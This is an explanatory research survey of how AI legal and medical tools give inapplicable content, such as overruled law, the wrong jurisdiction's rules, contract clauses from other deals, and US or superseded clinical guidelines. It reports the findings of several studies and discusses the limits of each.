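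These rates mix fabricated provisions and misread cases with real law from the wrong place or time. The researchers listed inapplicable authority as a contributing cause in 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw's tool. Multiplying these shares by the overall hallucination rates gives a rough estimate of 6%, 6% and 8% of all questions. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the others, but most of its hallucinations involved faulty reasoning about the documents it had found.

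The estimate is uncertain because it rests on roughly 12 to 15 answers per tool, one answer can have several causes, and the researchers had to infer causes by comparing the retrieved documents with the response. The category is also broader than inapplicable content. In one answer, Lexis+ AI responded to a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case on deadlines in tax court. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions and did not intend their rates to represent everyday legal work.

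An AI tool that draws on a database of real cases can still apply overruled law. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the undue burden test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled almost two years earlier. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that relied on *Casey* for the test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so a lawyer who checked only whether it was still good law would have found nothing wrong.

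Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though retrieval had supplied the current law. It cited three articles in support of the old undue burden test, but all three discuss the reversal of *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

In another answer, Westlaw's tool stated an exception to a rule about courts of equity without citing a source. The wording came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the tool writes its answer first and adds citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, the tool can repeat a claim from an overruled case while omitting the citation that would alert the reader.

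The governing law can change quickly. Ask Practical Law AI, for example, answered that in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the law could bar someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a firearm. But according to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional. The answer described the federal statute accurately but omitted the ruling that controlled in that region. In June 2024, about two months after the test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, which made the same answer much easier to defend.

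The tools also got some changes in the law right. When a question assumed a six-year time limit for certain retaliation claims, Lexis+ AI corrected the premise and cited the updated statute.

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) praises the study but describes it as outdated, and already behind the technology when it came out. Lexis+ AI's answers were changing even while the researchers were testing it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's products. The examples remain useful because they show errors that a better model could still make, such as citing a valid case that relies on an overruled one.

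Later work gives some reason to doubt that supplying documents is enough. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions for *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) about pairs of European Union laws in which one act repeals, corrects or extends the other. They also altered the supplied documents, for example by changing an effective date or the territory a rule covers. Models relied too readily on misleading legal documents, and larger models were more prone to this. Because the altered documents were false, the experiment measures reliance on corrupted text rather than the ability to choose between two genuine versions, which may be easier or harder.

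### Errors by place

There is less evidence on jurisdictions than on dates. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how well models know the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed any sign of where the person lived. They then gave each model each problem ten times per city and evaluated only the most common answer.

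The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Each had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the 900 summaries. They counted a hallucination as minor if the summary was mostly accurate, for example if it included the correct 21-day deadline for California landlords to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection.

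| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The gap was wider for serious errors, which were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Differences within Australia were even larger. When models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, 39% of the answers contained a hallucination. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and got it wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, but they didn't test this and had no access to the training data.

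The study doesn't measure how often a model applied one city's law to another, because the lawyers compared each summary only with the provision it cited. A wrong account of a Sydney tenant's rights could be the law of a different Australian state, an older version of the right law, or a rule that has never existed anywhere. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that didn't exist. The other errors were nonexistent section numbers or wrong descriptions of real laws.

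To find out how many of the errors were inapplicable content, someone would have to compare the wrong summaries with other places' laws, as Feng did with Medicaid income limits. Summaries would be harder to match than percentages, but the 322 major hallucinations are few enough for lawyers to check by hand.

### Court filings

Courts have recorded many filings that contained false legal material from an AI system. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by a French lawyer and scholar, listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker of such matters had reached 2,203 by October, including 1,264 from 2026. These counts cover only detected incidents and leave out filings that used AI without trouble, so they can't give an error rate.

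In principle, the database distinguishes outdated authority from invented cases. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* lists its types of inaccuracy as fabricated cases, false quotes from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and citations of cases that a court has since overturned. She analyzed which lawyers and tools were involved in 114 US incidents, so her analysis doesn't show how common each type is.

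Citations of outdated law seem to be rare. Of the 32 decisions that Charlotin lists from June 26 to July 8, 2025, none is labeled outdated. Nearly all involve fabricated material, often alongside false quotes or misrepresented cases. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quote and seven misrepresentations. Charlotin also seems to have no label for real law from the wrong jurisdiction, so such a citation might appear under "misrepresented", together with cases whose content the filing got wrong.

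The rarity of the label is poor evidence that the error is rare. A decision usually enters the database only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. A judge immediately suspects AI when a cited case doesn't exist, but has little reason to ask what software produced a citation to an overruled case, because lawyers were citing overruled cases long before chatbots.

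Legal publishers and rule-makers have also concentrated on invented material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the labels that Lexis plans to attach to suspect citations in court opinions: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quote, or a fictional holding. Florida amended its court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, and a Texas proposal covers fabricated citations, quotations and holdings. A lawyer who accurately quotes a case that a higher court has since overruled could satisfy the wording of the Florida rule, although the lawyer's older duties to the court would still apply.

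## How do clauses from other documents end up in a draft?

A contract can state the law correctly and still be wrong for its parties. Many clauses exist because of a particular feature of a deal, such as a lender, a regulator's approval or a price paid in stages. If a deal lacks that feature, the clause is inapplicable, however well drafted it is. In *Contractual Deepfakes*, a critique of using language models to write contracts, Mik (2026) calls a contract "viable" only if it suits the transaction and complies with local law. A sale contract with provisions specific to leases fails that standard, even if a court would enforce it.

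### An invented example

The following contract is invented. Marlow Bakery, a small company in Ohio, hires a freelance designer, Lena Ortiz, to build an online shop for a fixed fee of $9,000. They agree by email that Ortiz will never owe the bakery more than her fee if something goes wrong. The draft has five clauses:

1. "The Designer shall deliver the Shop by September 30." This one belongs. The deal has a designer, a shop and a deadline.
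2. "The Guarantor shall pay any sum that the Client fails to pay." Leases to new companies often include a third person who promises to cover the rent. Nobody has that role here, so the clause gives Ortiz no protection, although she may think it does.
3. "The Client may keep back the Retention Amount until the Completion Accounts are final." The draft defines neither term. Accountants prepare completion accounts after the sale of a company, so that the buyer and seller can adjust the price. The bakery isn't buying a company, so these accounts will never exist, and it could argue that it may hold money back forever.
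4. "This Agreement takes effect once the Financial Conduct Authority approves the change of control." The Authority regulates financial firms in the UK, and its approval matters when someone buys one. Read literally, the clause prevents the contract from ever taking effect, because nobody will ask a British regulator to approve a bakery's website.
5. "The Designer shall compensate the Client for all losses arising from the Shop." Everything this clause mentions exists, but it removes the limit that the parties agreed. If the shop fails over a holiday weekend and the bakery loses $40,000 in orders, Ortiz could owe $40,000 instead of $9,000.

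A search for undefined terms would flag the guarantor, the retention amount and the completion accounts, but not the compensation clause, which could cost Ortiz more than four times her fee. Unlimited liability suits some deals, such as one where the designer charges extra for taking the risk. Only the emails show that this isn't such a deal, and a model that never received them would have had no evidence of that.

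### Lawyers copy too

Lawyers reused clauses from earlier contracts long before language models existed. In *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, Anderson and Manns used text analysis on 12,000 public-company merger agreements from a 20-year period to identify the earlier agreement that served as the template for each deal. They also found a lot of "editorial churning". *The Endless Inefficiency of M&A Drafting* (Adams on Contract Drafting) quotes their description of this as unnecessary edits that seem cosmetic. Heavy editing is therefore poor evidence that someone has adapted the old text to the new deal.

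Starting from an old contract is often sensible. Buccola and Hoffman argue in *Precedent Terms* that when standardizing a term would cost more than it is worth, negotiators may do best to anchor on earlier deals and argue about how much those deals should count. Problems start when drafters no longer know why a clause was written. West (2024) describes how this happens with clauses that exclude certain losses from compensation. A capable lawyer writes the clause to solve a real problem, and it becomes standard in one industry. It then spreads to contracts in other industries, and drafters forget what it was for.

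A clause can also lose its meaning while still in use within its own industry. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) studies the *pari passu* ("on equal footing") clause, a standard provision in government debt contracts that almost no one seems to understand. In 2011, New York courts began to interpret one version of it in a way that put a multi-trillion-dollar market at risk, but meaningful revisions didn't appear until late 2014. According to the account summarized in *Black Hole Apparitions* (Bernstein, 2017), a response to that paper, such a clause loses its meaning when drafters repeat it by rote and vary it more or less at random, while no court or industry body confirms what it means.

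A later study partly explains why lawyers took three years to change a clause that could threaten a market that size. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) examined the no-recourse clause, which typically stops a party from suing the people behind the company it contracted with. Its preliminary finding was that widespread revision depended on industry-wide events that signaled that other lawyers were about to revise their clauses too. A drafter may therefore keep a doubtful clause simply because everyone else still has it.

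Contracts about AI are also slow to change. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare. It concluded that many provisions are a poor fit for work people now do with AI.

Nobody seems to have counted how many clauses in human-drafted contracts belong to some other deal. Even a good count for models would be hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with.

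### Copied text in medical records

Researchers have been able to count copied text in medicine because hospitals keep every version of a patient's notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analyzed about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's earlier notes and half from other people's.

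In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined how often duplicated text was wrong. They checked the copied text in 173 notes by trainee doctors in one intensive care unit against test results, medication records and orders. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was due to receive.

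The closest match to inapplicable content is what Grattan and colleagues call a temporal error, a statement that was once accurate but no longer is. One note said that a patient's oxygen reading had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. Since someone first wrote those words, the reading had fallen and the team had restarted the drug. There were 58 temporal errors, 11% of the total, or about one for every three notes.

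That count is probably too low. Grattan and colleagues classified "No new imaging", copied from a note two days earlier, as a different kind of error because the patient had since had two scans, though the statement may well have been true when someone first wrote it. Temporal errors were somewhat more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, but the correlation was weak (0.22), and a single reviewer checked all the notes.

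Copied text can also be wrong for the patient. Clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* described the risks of pasting text into the wrong patient's chart and carrying forward a care plan that didn't suit the patient. All of them said copying can increase errors.

### What have studies of model-drafted documents measured?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often model-drafted contracts contain clauses that belong in another document. Several measured something close.

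For *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) asked four small, cheap models to write single clauses for technology contracts. The 8,869 graded clauses covered 22 types of clause, 34 ways a clause can fail, and three kinds of customer (businesses, consumers and governments). A panel of three models scored each clause on nine dimensions from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (dangerous), and the worst score became the final grade. People reviewed about 10% of the results.

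Only 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, while 36.3% received a 3 and 22.9% a 4, meaning that the clause was problematic or might be unenforceable. "Contextual mismatch" is one of the study's eight families of failure. It has no rate of its own, but the separate scores give some indication of how common it was. The models did comparatively well at suiting clauses to the parties, business and industry in the prompt, and worst on compliance and jurisdiction, including adapting clauses to local consumer law. Clauses for consumer contracts received a 4 more often (27.2%) than those for business contracts (22.0%).

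These results probably make imported clauses look rarer than they are. A model that has to return one clause of a named type can't add a second clause from another deal, and there is no surrounding contract whose definitions the clause could conflict with. The jurisdiction scores are also hard to interpret, because Narayanan and Singh didn't tie the study to any one legal system. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both one of the three judges and one of the four models tested, although it had the highest share of clauses graded 4 or 5.

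In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one important clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. Six models read the rest of the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose among four accounts of what the parties had agreed. The models chose correctly 87% of the time. Their accuracy was 93.6% when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal term, but fell to 59.8% when it reversed that term.

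All six models failed on the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a convention. One was a license that let the licensee transfer its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, every model chose the same wrong answer. This looks like the default variant, with the models answering as if each contract had the usual clause. The split between usual and reversed clauses is only suggestive, because Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort them.

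But the models did more than repeat standard terms. They got about six in ten of the reversed clauses right, while a program that only repeated standard terms would score close to zero. This is hard to reconcile with Mik's stronger claim that language models have no sense of context. Lawyers also tended to favor conventional terms. In a smaller test with three contracts, they did worse than lay readers on an unusual agreement to supply bottles, mostly because they chose a common arrangement that wasn't in the contract. Only 48 lawyers and judges took part.

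Arbel and Hoffman's test, in which a model predicts a hidden clause, differs from drafting in two ways. A drafting model may have instructions about the term in question, which should help. It also determines how many clauses to write, which the test doesn't involve.

A study by LegalBenchmarks.ai tested drafting by giving 30 real tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience, according to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025). The lawyers' first drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, about the same as the average for the tools, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%. "Reliable" meant factually accurate and legally adequate, so the figures don't isolate imported clauses. Two other observations are more relevant to imported clauses. The lawyers were better at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the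 other side, the kind of mistake that left Ortiz without her limit on liability. And when a task required combining a template, a term sheet and emails, every tool got company details wrong or left some out. The study tested 2025 products, and current models are much stronger.

Other tests use scoring rules that could miss an imported clause. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a model for Japanese law, describes a test in which models wrote contracts from a term sheet and were scored on whether each draft correctly implemented every row. The model's best version scored 0.829 on six contracts. A draft could get full marks even with ten added clauses from another deal, as long as it implemented every row and the extra clauses didn't conflict with any of them. *Thomson* (2026) includes a test with 100 drafting requests and a check that the output is the kind of document requested. That check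 would catch a lease written in place of a sale contract, but it might miss a lease clause inside a sale contract.

Surplus text may raise a draft's score on some criteria. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had law students rate work by a junior lawyer and five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting. An extra clause can make a document seem more comprehensive, and a reader who doesn't know the deal well has no reason to mark the document down for it.

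Extra provisions can also improve an agreement. In *LawFlow* (2025), a legal expert compared agreements written by law students with ones written by a model, and preferred the model's version in one of two cases, partly because it included provisions for children that the students had neglected. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they show why someone has to judge whether each unrequested clause suits the parties, rather than just count the clauses.

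Privacy policies are easier to check because the app's behavior is observable. *PrivPRISM* (2026), a study of Android apps, found that developers widely reuse generic policies written to cover several apps or services, and that these rarely match what a particular app does with data. For policies written by models, *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity* (2025) lists typical mismatches but doesn't report how often they occur. In one, the policy says that the app collects no data, which would be correct for a simpler app, but this app asks for access to contacts, location and the microphone. Most of the other mismatches are omissions, such as a policy that doesn't mention the advertising networks built into the app.

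### Finding the source

A clause that a person copies normally comes from an existing document. The record system in Grattan and colleagues' hospital labels every character in a note by how it got there, so the researchers could highlight the copied text, and they found another author's words in 46% of the notes. Anderson and Manns could recover templates from the wording of the agreements alone.

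A source document helps because the reviewer can compare the situation it was written for with the current one. Suppose the bakery's lawyer had adapted a contract written for the sale of a British finance company. A reviewer who opened that contract would see at once where the completion accounts and the regulator came from, and would know to look for other leftovers, such as the unlimited compensation clause.

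A model that drafts from its weights usually leaves no record of where a clause came from. It doesn't store its training contracts as separate files, and a clause may combine patterns from thousands of them. The reviewer has to work out from the wording what kind of deal the clause was meant for, which is easy with "Completion Accounts" and nearly impossible with "all losses". A model that works from a template or retrieved contracts can leave a record. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells legal software, recommends that every AI suggestion link to a specific template, past contract or rule in the company's drafting guide. The link shows where the text came from, but someone still has to decide whether it fits the deal.

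Human drafters lose track of sources too. In *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati describe how lawyers often explain terms that no one understands with myths about their origin. Comparing a model's draft with published agreements might help. A close match would show what kind of deal uses the clause, though it couldn't prove that the model learned it there.

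## How often do models give medical guidance from the wrong country or year?

Medical advice from another country, or from an earlier edition of a guideline, may contain nothing odd, whereas a contract clause from the wrong kind of deal often mentions something out of place, such as a regulator with no role in the transaction. Clinical guidelines are recommendations on diagnosis and treatment that professional societies and health authorities publish and periodically revise. They differ between countries partly because health systems weigh cost, speed and radiation exposure differently. When doctors suspect a stroke, for example, US protocols favor a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French protocols favor early MRI, which helps to identify the cause. Advice to order a CT scan, which is standard in Boston, could therefore disrupt the normal procedure in Lille.

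### Brain scans in the US and elsewhere

In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) tested what models recommend when medical guidelines differ between countries. They wrote 30 short fictional cases based on their experience at a hospital in Lille. In each case, a US guideline conflicted with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society. The guidelines disagreed on whether to scan the patient, which scan to use, when to do it, or what technical settings to use.

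They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 in March and April 2025. A neuroradiologist and a trainee compared each answer with both guidelines and agreed on 93% of their ratings.

In the first test, the prompt described the case without naming a country or guideline. All three models followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Mistral is a French company and DeepSeek is Chinese, so which guideline a model follows doesn't seem to depend on where its developer is based. The researchers think the main cause is the large share of US material in the training data.

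The 90% figure measures how often the models default to US guidance and isn't an error rate. An American doctor would have received the right answer in those 27 cases, and nothing in the prompts indicated that the doctor was in France. The researchers also chose only cases where guidelines conflict, so the figure doesn't show how often a French doctor would get US advice in everyday practice.

The second test is better evidence of error because the prompt told the model which guideline to use. The researchers asked about each case twice, once naming the US guideline and once naming the other guideline. They repeated these questions with web search turned on, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

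| | DeepSeek R1, US | DeepSeek R1, other | o3, US | o3, other | Mistral Large, US | Mistral Large, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline named | 26 | 9 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 9 |
| Named, with web search | 24 | 15 | 27 | 24 | 25 | 19 |
| Named, with full text | 28 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 24 |

When the prompt only named the guideline, the models were right 77–87% of the time on US guidelines and 30–37% of the time on non-US guidelines. These figures don't show how many of the wrong answers followed the US guideline instead. Many probably followed it, since Bazerbachi and colleagues found that the models rarely suggested an incorrect or nonexistent examination.

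Attaching the full text raised the score on non-US guidelines to 80–90%, and the remaining differences between US and other guidelines were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that the models could apply a foreign guideline but often didn't know its contents. In the study of Chinese civil law, some models improved a lot after a reminder that contained no legal text, which suggests that they knew the law but hadn't applied it. Naming the guideline served as a similar reminder in the medical study, but without the full text most answers were still wrong.

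Web search helped less than the full text. The researchers counted it as an improvement for o3 and Mistral but not for DeepSeek, whose rise from 9 to 15 could be due to chance in such a small sample. Some of the gains may also come from differences other than the added material, because the researchers ran the search and PDF tests on the companies' public chat sites but ran the plain tests through a direct connection to the models.

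MedGemma 1.5, a Google model specialized in medical text and images, did worse. When the prompt named no guideline, it followed the US one in 19 of the 30 cases, the other one in none, and neither in 11. When the prompt named a guideline, it was right on 15 of the US ones and only 1 of the others. It has 4 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, so its size may explain its worse results more than its medical training does.

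### Does the language of the question matter?

The researchers also translated the cases into French. The models still followed the US guideline in 24 to 26 of the 30 cases. When the French prompt named no guideline, MedGemma gave 18 US answers and 2 others. French is only a weak hint about where a doctor works, and it's no reason to prefer the non-US guideline when that guideline is British. But the results show that French-speaking doctors can't rely on writing in French to get French guidance.

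Language made a much larger difference in Wong's *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026). Wong described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese or Hindi, though it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the Japanese count from 0 to 14 of 30, and adding that the patient was in Tokyo lowered the English count from 9 to 2.

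Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits, such as Japan's practice of going to a clinic first. This fits Wang and Suresh's finding that the assumed country often changes with the language of the prompt. But inferred location can't be the whole explanation, because the emergency-room rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every prompt placed the patient in the United States.

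The experiment covers one model and one set of symptoms, with no answers from doctors in each country for comparison, so it shows that the advice changes with language and location but not which advice is wrong. The different result for brain scans may be due to the kind of knowledge involved. A model could easily have learned that Japanese patients tend to see a clinic first without learning what a French radiology society recommends for a particular scan.

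### Colorectal cancer screening in four countries

In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025), four researchers put the same 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 on the same day from Canada, Italy, Romania and the UK. The cases covered who should be screened for colorectal cancer, how to interpret the results, and when to repeat a colonoscopy. The researchers compared the answers with local guidelines, or with the judgment of local surgeons where the guidelines had gaps.

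| Country and language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, English | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| UK, English | 30 | 17 | 7 |
| Italy, English | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Italy, Italian | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| Romania, English | 22 | 32 | 0 |
| Romania, Romanian | 22 | 32 | 0 |

Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but no incorrect ones, so it isn't clear that ChatGPT gave Romanian doctors the worst answers. The grading standard also differed between countries. Italy and Romania had no complete national guidelines for follow-up after a test or the removal of a polyp (a growth that can become cancerous), so two surgeons from each country judged those answers by local practice. Their grading may have been more or less lenient than grading against a written guideline.

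Like the comparison of legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, the study can't show how often a wrong answer matched another place's rule. One wrong answer told a 65-year-old to have annual screening after the removal of a polyp, when the guidelines recommended waiting three years. Annual screening may or may not be standard for such a patient in another country. The "partly correct" rating is also hard to interpret because it covers both missing details and minor inaccuracies.

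### The same patient under two sets of guidance

The models in both of those studies date from early 2025, apart from MedGemma. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven smaller Gemini models, the newest of which was Gemini 3.8 Flash. BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference, publishes separate US and International editions on some topics. They used the differences between these editions to generate 731 patient cases, each with separate grading criteria for the two editions. The prompt stated the region.

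Without search or a guideline in the prompt, the models scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions than on the International ones. The published gains and final scores imply that about 69% of the US answers and 58% of the International answers followed the guidance.

Some of the failures on International cases have causes other than applying US guidance. The models also failed about 31% of the US cases, where US guidance was correct. If that is the normal failure rate for cases this difficult, region would account for only about a quarter of the International failures (11 of 42 percentage points). This is a rough estimate, because a case can be harder in one edition than the other, and a model can fail the US and International versions of a case for different reasons.

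Bergamaschi and colleagues saw US guidance in some of the International answers. A response might use British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance or giving Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid), but apply diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the US. A British doctor could easily assume from the familiar terms that the advice was local.

Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points and left the US score almost unchanged. Supplying the matching edition raised the International score by 18.9 points to 77.0%, compared with 82.4% for the US. Supplying the wrong region's edition pushed both scores well below where they had started. A hospital that gives a model guidelines from the wrong country could therefore get worse advice than if it gave the model none.

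Google researchers ran these tests on Google models and used Gemini models to write the cases and grade the answers. Both editions come from the same publisher, and the International edition draws partly on US guidelines, so it doesn't match any one country's rules.

Doctors often depart from guidelines too. In a separate part of the study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases that weren't specifically about regional differences, and 50.5% of the plans followed the guidance. Most of the lower ratings came from omissions, and over half the cases involved hospital or specialist care outside these doctors' usual work. This part of the study didn't measure how often doctors apply another country's guidance, which would be the relevant comparison.

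### Current and superseded guidelines

A recommendation can also become wrong for new patients when a medical society revises its guideline. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built TempoMed-Bench to test for this. They collected more than 20,000 guideline articles and used a language model to link successive editions by the same organization on the same topic. A model then extracted recommendations that had changed, and another checked that the two versions addressed the same decision. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions.

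One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks whether she is obese. She isn't under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she is under the 2024 guideline, because her waist measurement confirms excess body fat and she has related diseases.

The question names the society and the year 2024, so it specifies which edition applies. The five options are the 2024 answer, the 2022 answer, two distractors that match neither edition, and "I do not know". One distractor is to diagnose obesity from her waist alone, and the other is to wait until her BMI reaches 25 before making any diagnosis.

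GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05% of the time, and a distractor 2.87% of the time. It said it didn't know in 2.50% of cases, and the remaining 8.89% of its responses were invalid. Among the wrong options it chose, the outdated share was therefore:

15.05 ÷ (15.05 + 2.87) = 0.84

This is an estimate of the wrong-context share. A model that chose at random among the three wrong options would pick the outdated one 33% of the time. The same calculation gives between 55% and 85% for the 14 models in the study, including these seven:

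| Model | Current (%) | Outdated (%) | Distractor (%) | Outdated share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.05 | 18.49 | 6.33 | 74% |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68 | 15.58 | 6.33 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.16 | 22.65 | 18.82 | 55% |

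GPT-5's share drops from 84% to 56% if its invalid responses are counted as wrong answers. A high share doesn't mean that a model often gives outdated advice. GPT-4o has one of the highest shares but chose the outdated option least often, partly because it answered "I do not know" to over a third of the questions.

### Are the distractors too easy to rule out?

The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. The instructions for writing the questions required the wrong options to be medically plausible, but the published examples suggest that some are weak.

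In one question, a radiotherapy department is replacing its paper safety checklists and wants faster audits and automatic alerts. One distractor keeps the paper checklists and avoids automation, and the other automates everything, removes human checks and skips the risk analysis. Anyone who has read the question can reject both without knowing any guideline. The outdated answer, a basic electronic checklist, is at least sensible.

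Weak distractors could explain the whole result. If a model ruled out both distractors on three quarters of the questions it gets wrong, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, it would choose the outdated option in 75% + (25% ÷ 3), or about 83%, of its errors. That is almost exactly GPT-5's figure. Weak distractors would also explain why this share is higher for stronger models, which should be better at ruling them out.

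Each outdated answer was a real recommendation in an earlier edition, so it still counts as inapplicable content. But models might not produce these answers without seeing them on a list, so the 84% is weak evidence that wrong answers match real variants more often than chance predicts. Stronger evidence would come from open-ended questions, or from multiple-choice questions whose other wrong options seem as plausible as the outdated answer to doctors unfamiliar with the guideline.

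### Asking for the older guidance

Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question to the older guideline's year, which made the outdated option correct. Each model's accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the original questions. In one comparison, GPT-5 got 79.7% of the current questions right and 37.7% of the historical ones. Doctors and researchers need historical guidance when they interpret an old study or review a past treatment decision.

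GPT-5 got fewer than half the historical questions right, which is worse than a model would do by ruling out both distractors and guessing between the two editions, so weak distractors can't explain this drop. GPT-5 seems to have favored the current recommendation even when the question named an earlier year, much as the models in the Chinese study favored the new Civil Code.

But the wording of the options may contribute to this preference. In the checklist question, the current answer is the longest and most thorough, and it repeats the automatic alerts the department said it wanted. A reader who knew nothing about either edition might choose it for both years. Such cues would make models seem to know current guidance better, and old guidance worse, than they do.

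In another test, the researchers took recommendations that had changed once and asked models whether they agreed with the old and new versions as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched at the right year for only 3.6% of the recommendations, and its answers were inconsistent for 78%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because each recommendation required 54 answers and one stray answer could make the pattern inconsistent. The scoring also required models to agree with the old version in every year before the change, including 2000, although the older guidelines in the benchmark date from 2001 or later.

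Search tools gave mixed results. ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's score from 79.7% to 85.3% on current questions and from 37.7% to 51.9% on historical ones. Biomni lowered GPT-5's score on current questions by about three points and raised its score on historical ones by six. In one failure the researchers examined, the software had found the right guideline, but the model still answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to conflicting documents that a web search had added to the prompt.

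Accuracy on current guidance declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Medical societies often revise a guideline after new trials appear, so a model may have been trained on the evidence before the guideline changed. Familiar wording or an obviously sensible option could also help it guess correctly.

In a more recent study of outdated guidance, Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 cases about recommendations in the US edition of BMJ Best Practice that changed between December 2025 and September 2026. When the prompt supplied no documents, an average of 70.9% of the models' answers followed the revised guidance. The researchers report that the models often gave the old recommendation instead, but they don't say in what share of the failures.

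Web search added 4.6 points, and supplying the revised edition added 15.0. Supplying the old edition lowered every model's score to well below where it started. The questions were open-ended, so models had to produce the outdated advice themselves rather than choose it from a list. The finding is therefore useful support for TempoMed-Bench, even though it doesn't include the share of answers based on guidance from the wrong country or year.

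### Old advice when the new evidence is in the prompt

A model given the new guideline may still leave part of the change out of its answer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions drawn from the same collection of guidelines as TempoMed-Bench. Each prompt contained the old recommendation, its date, and evidence from the updated guideline, and the model had to write the new recommendation.

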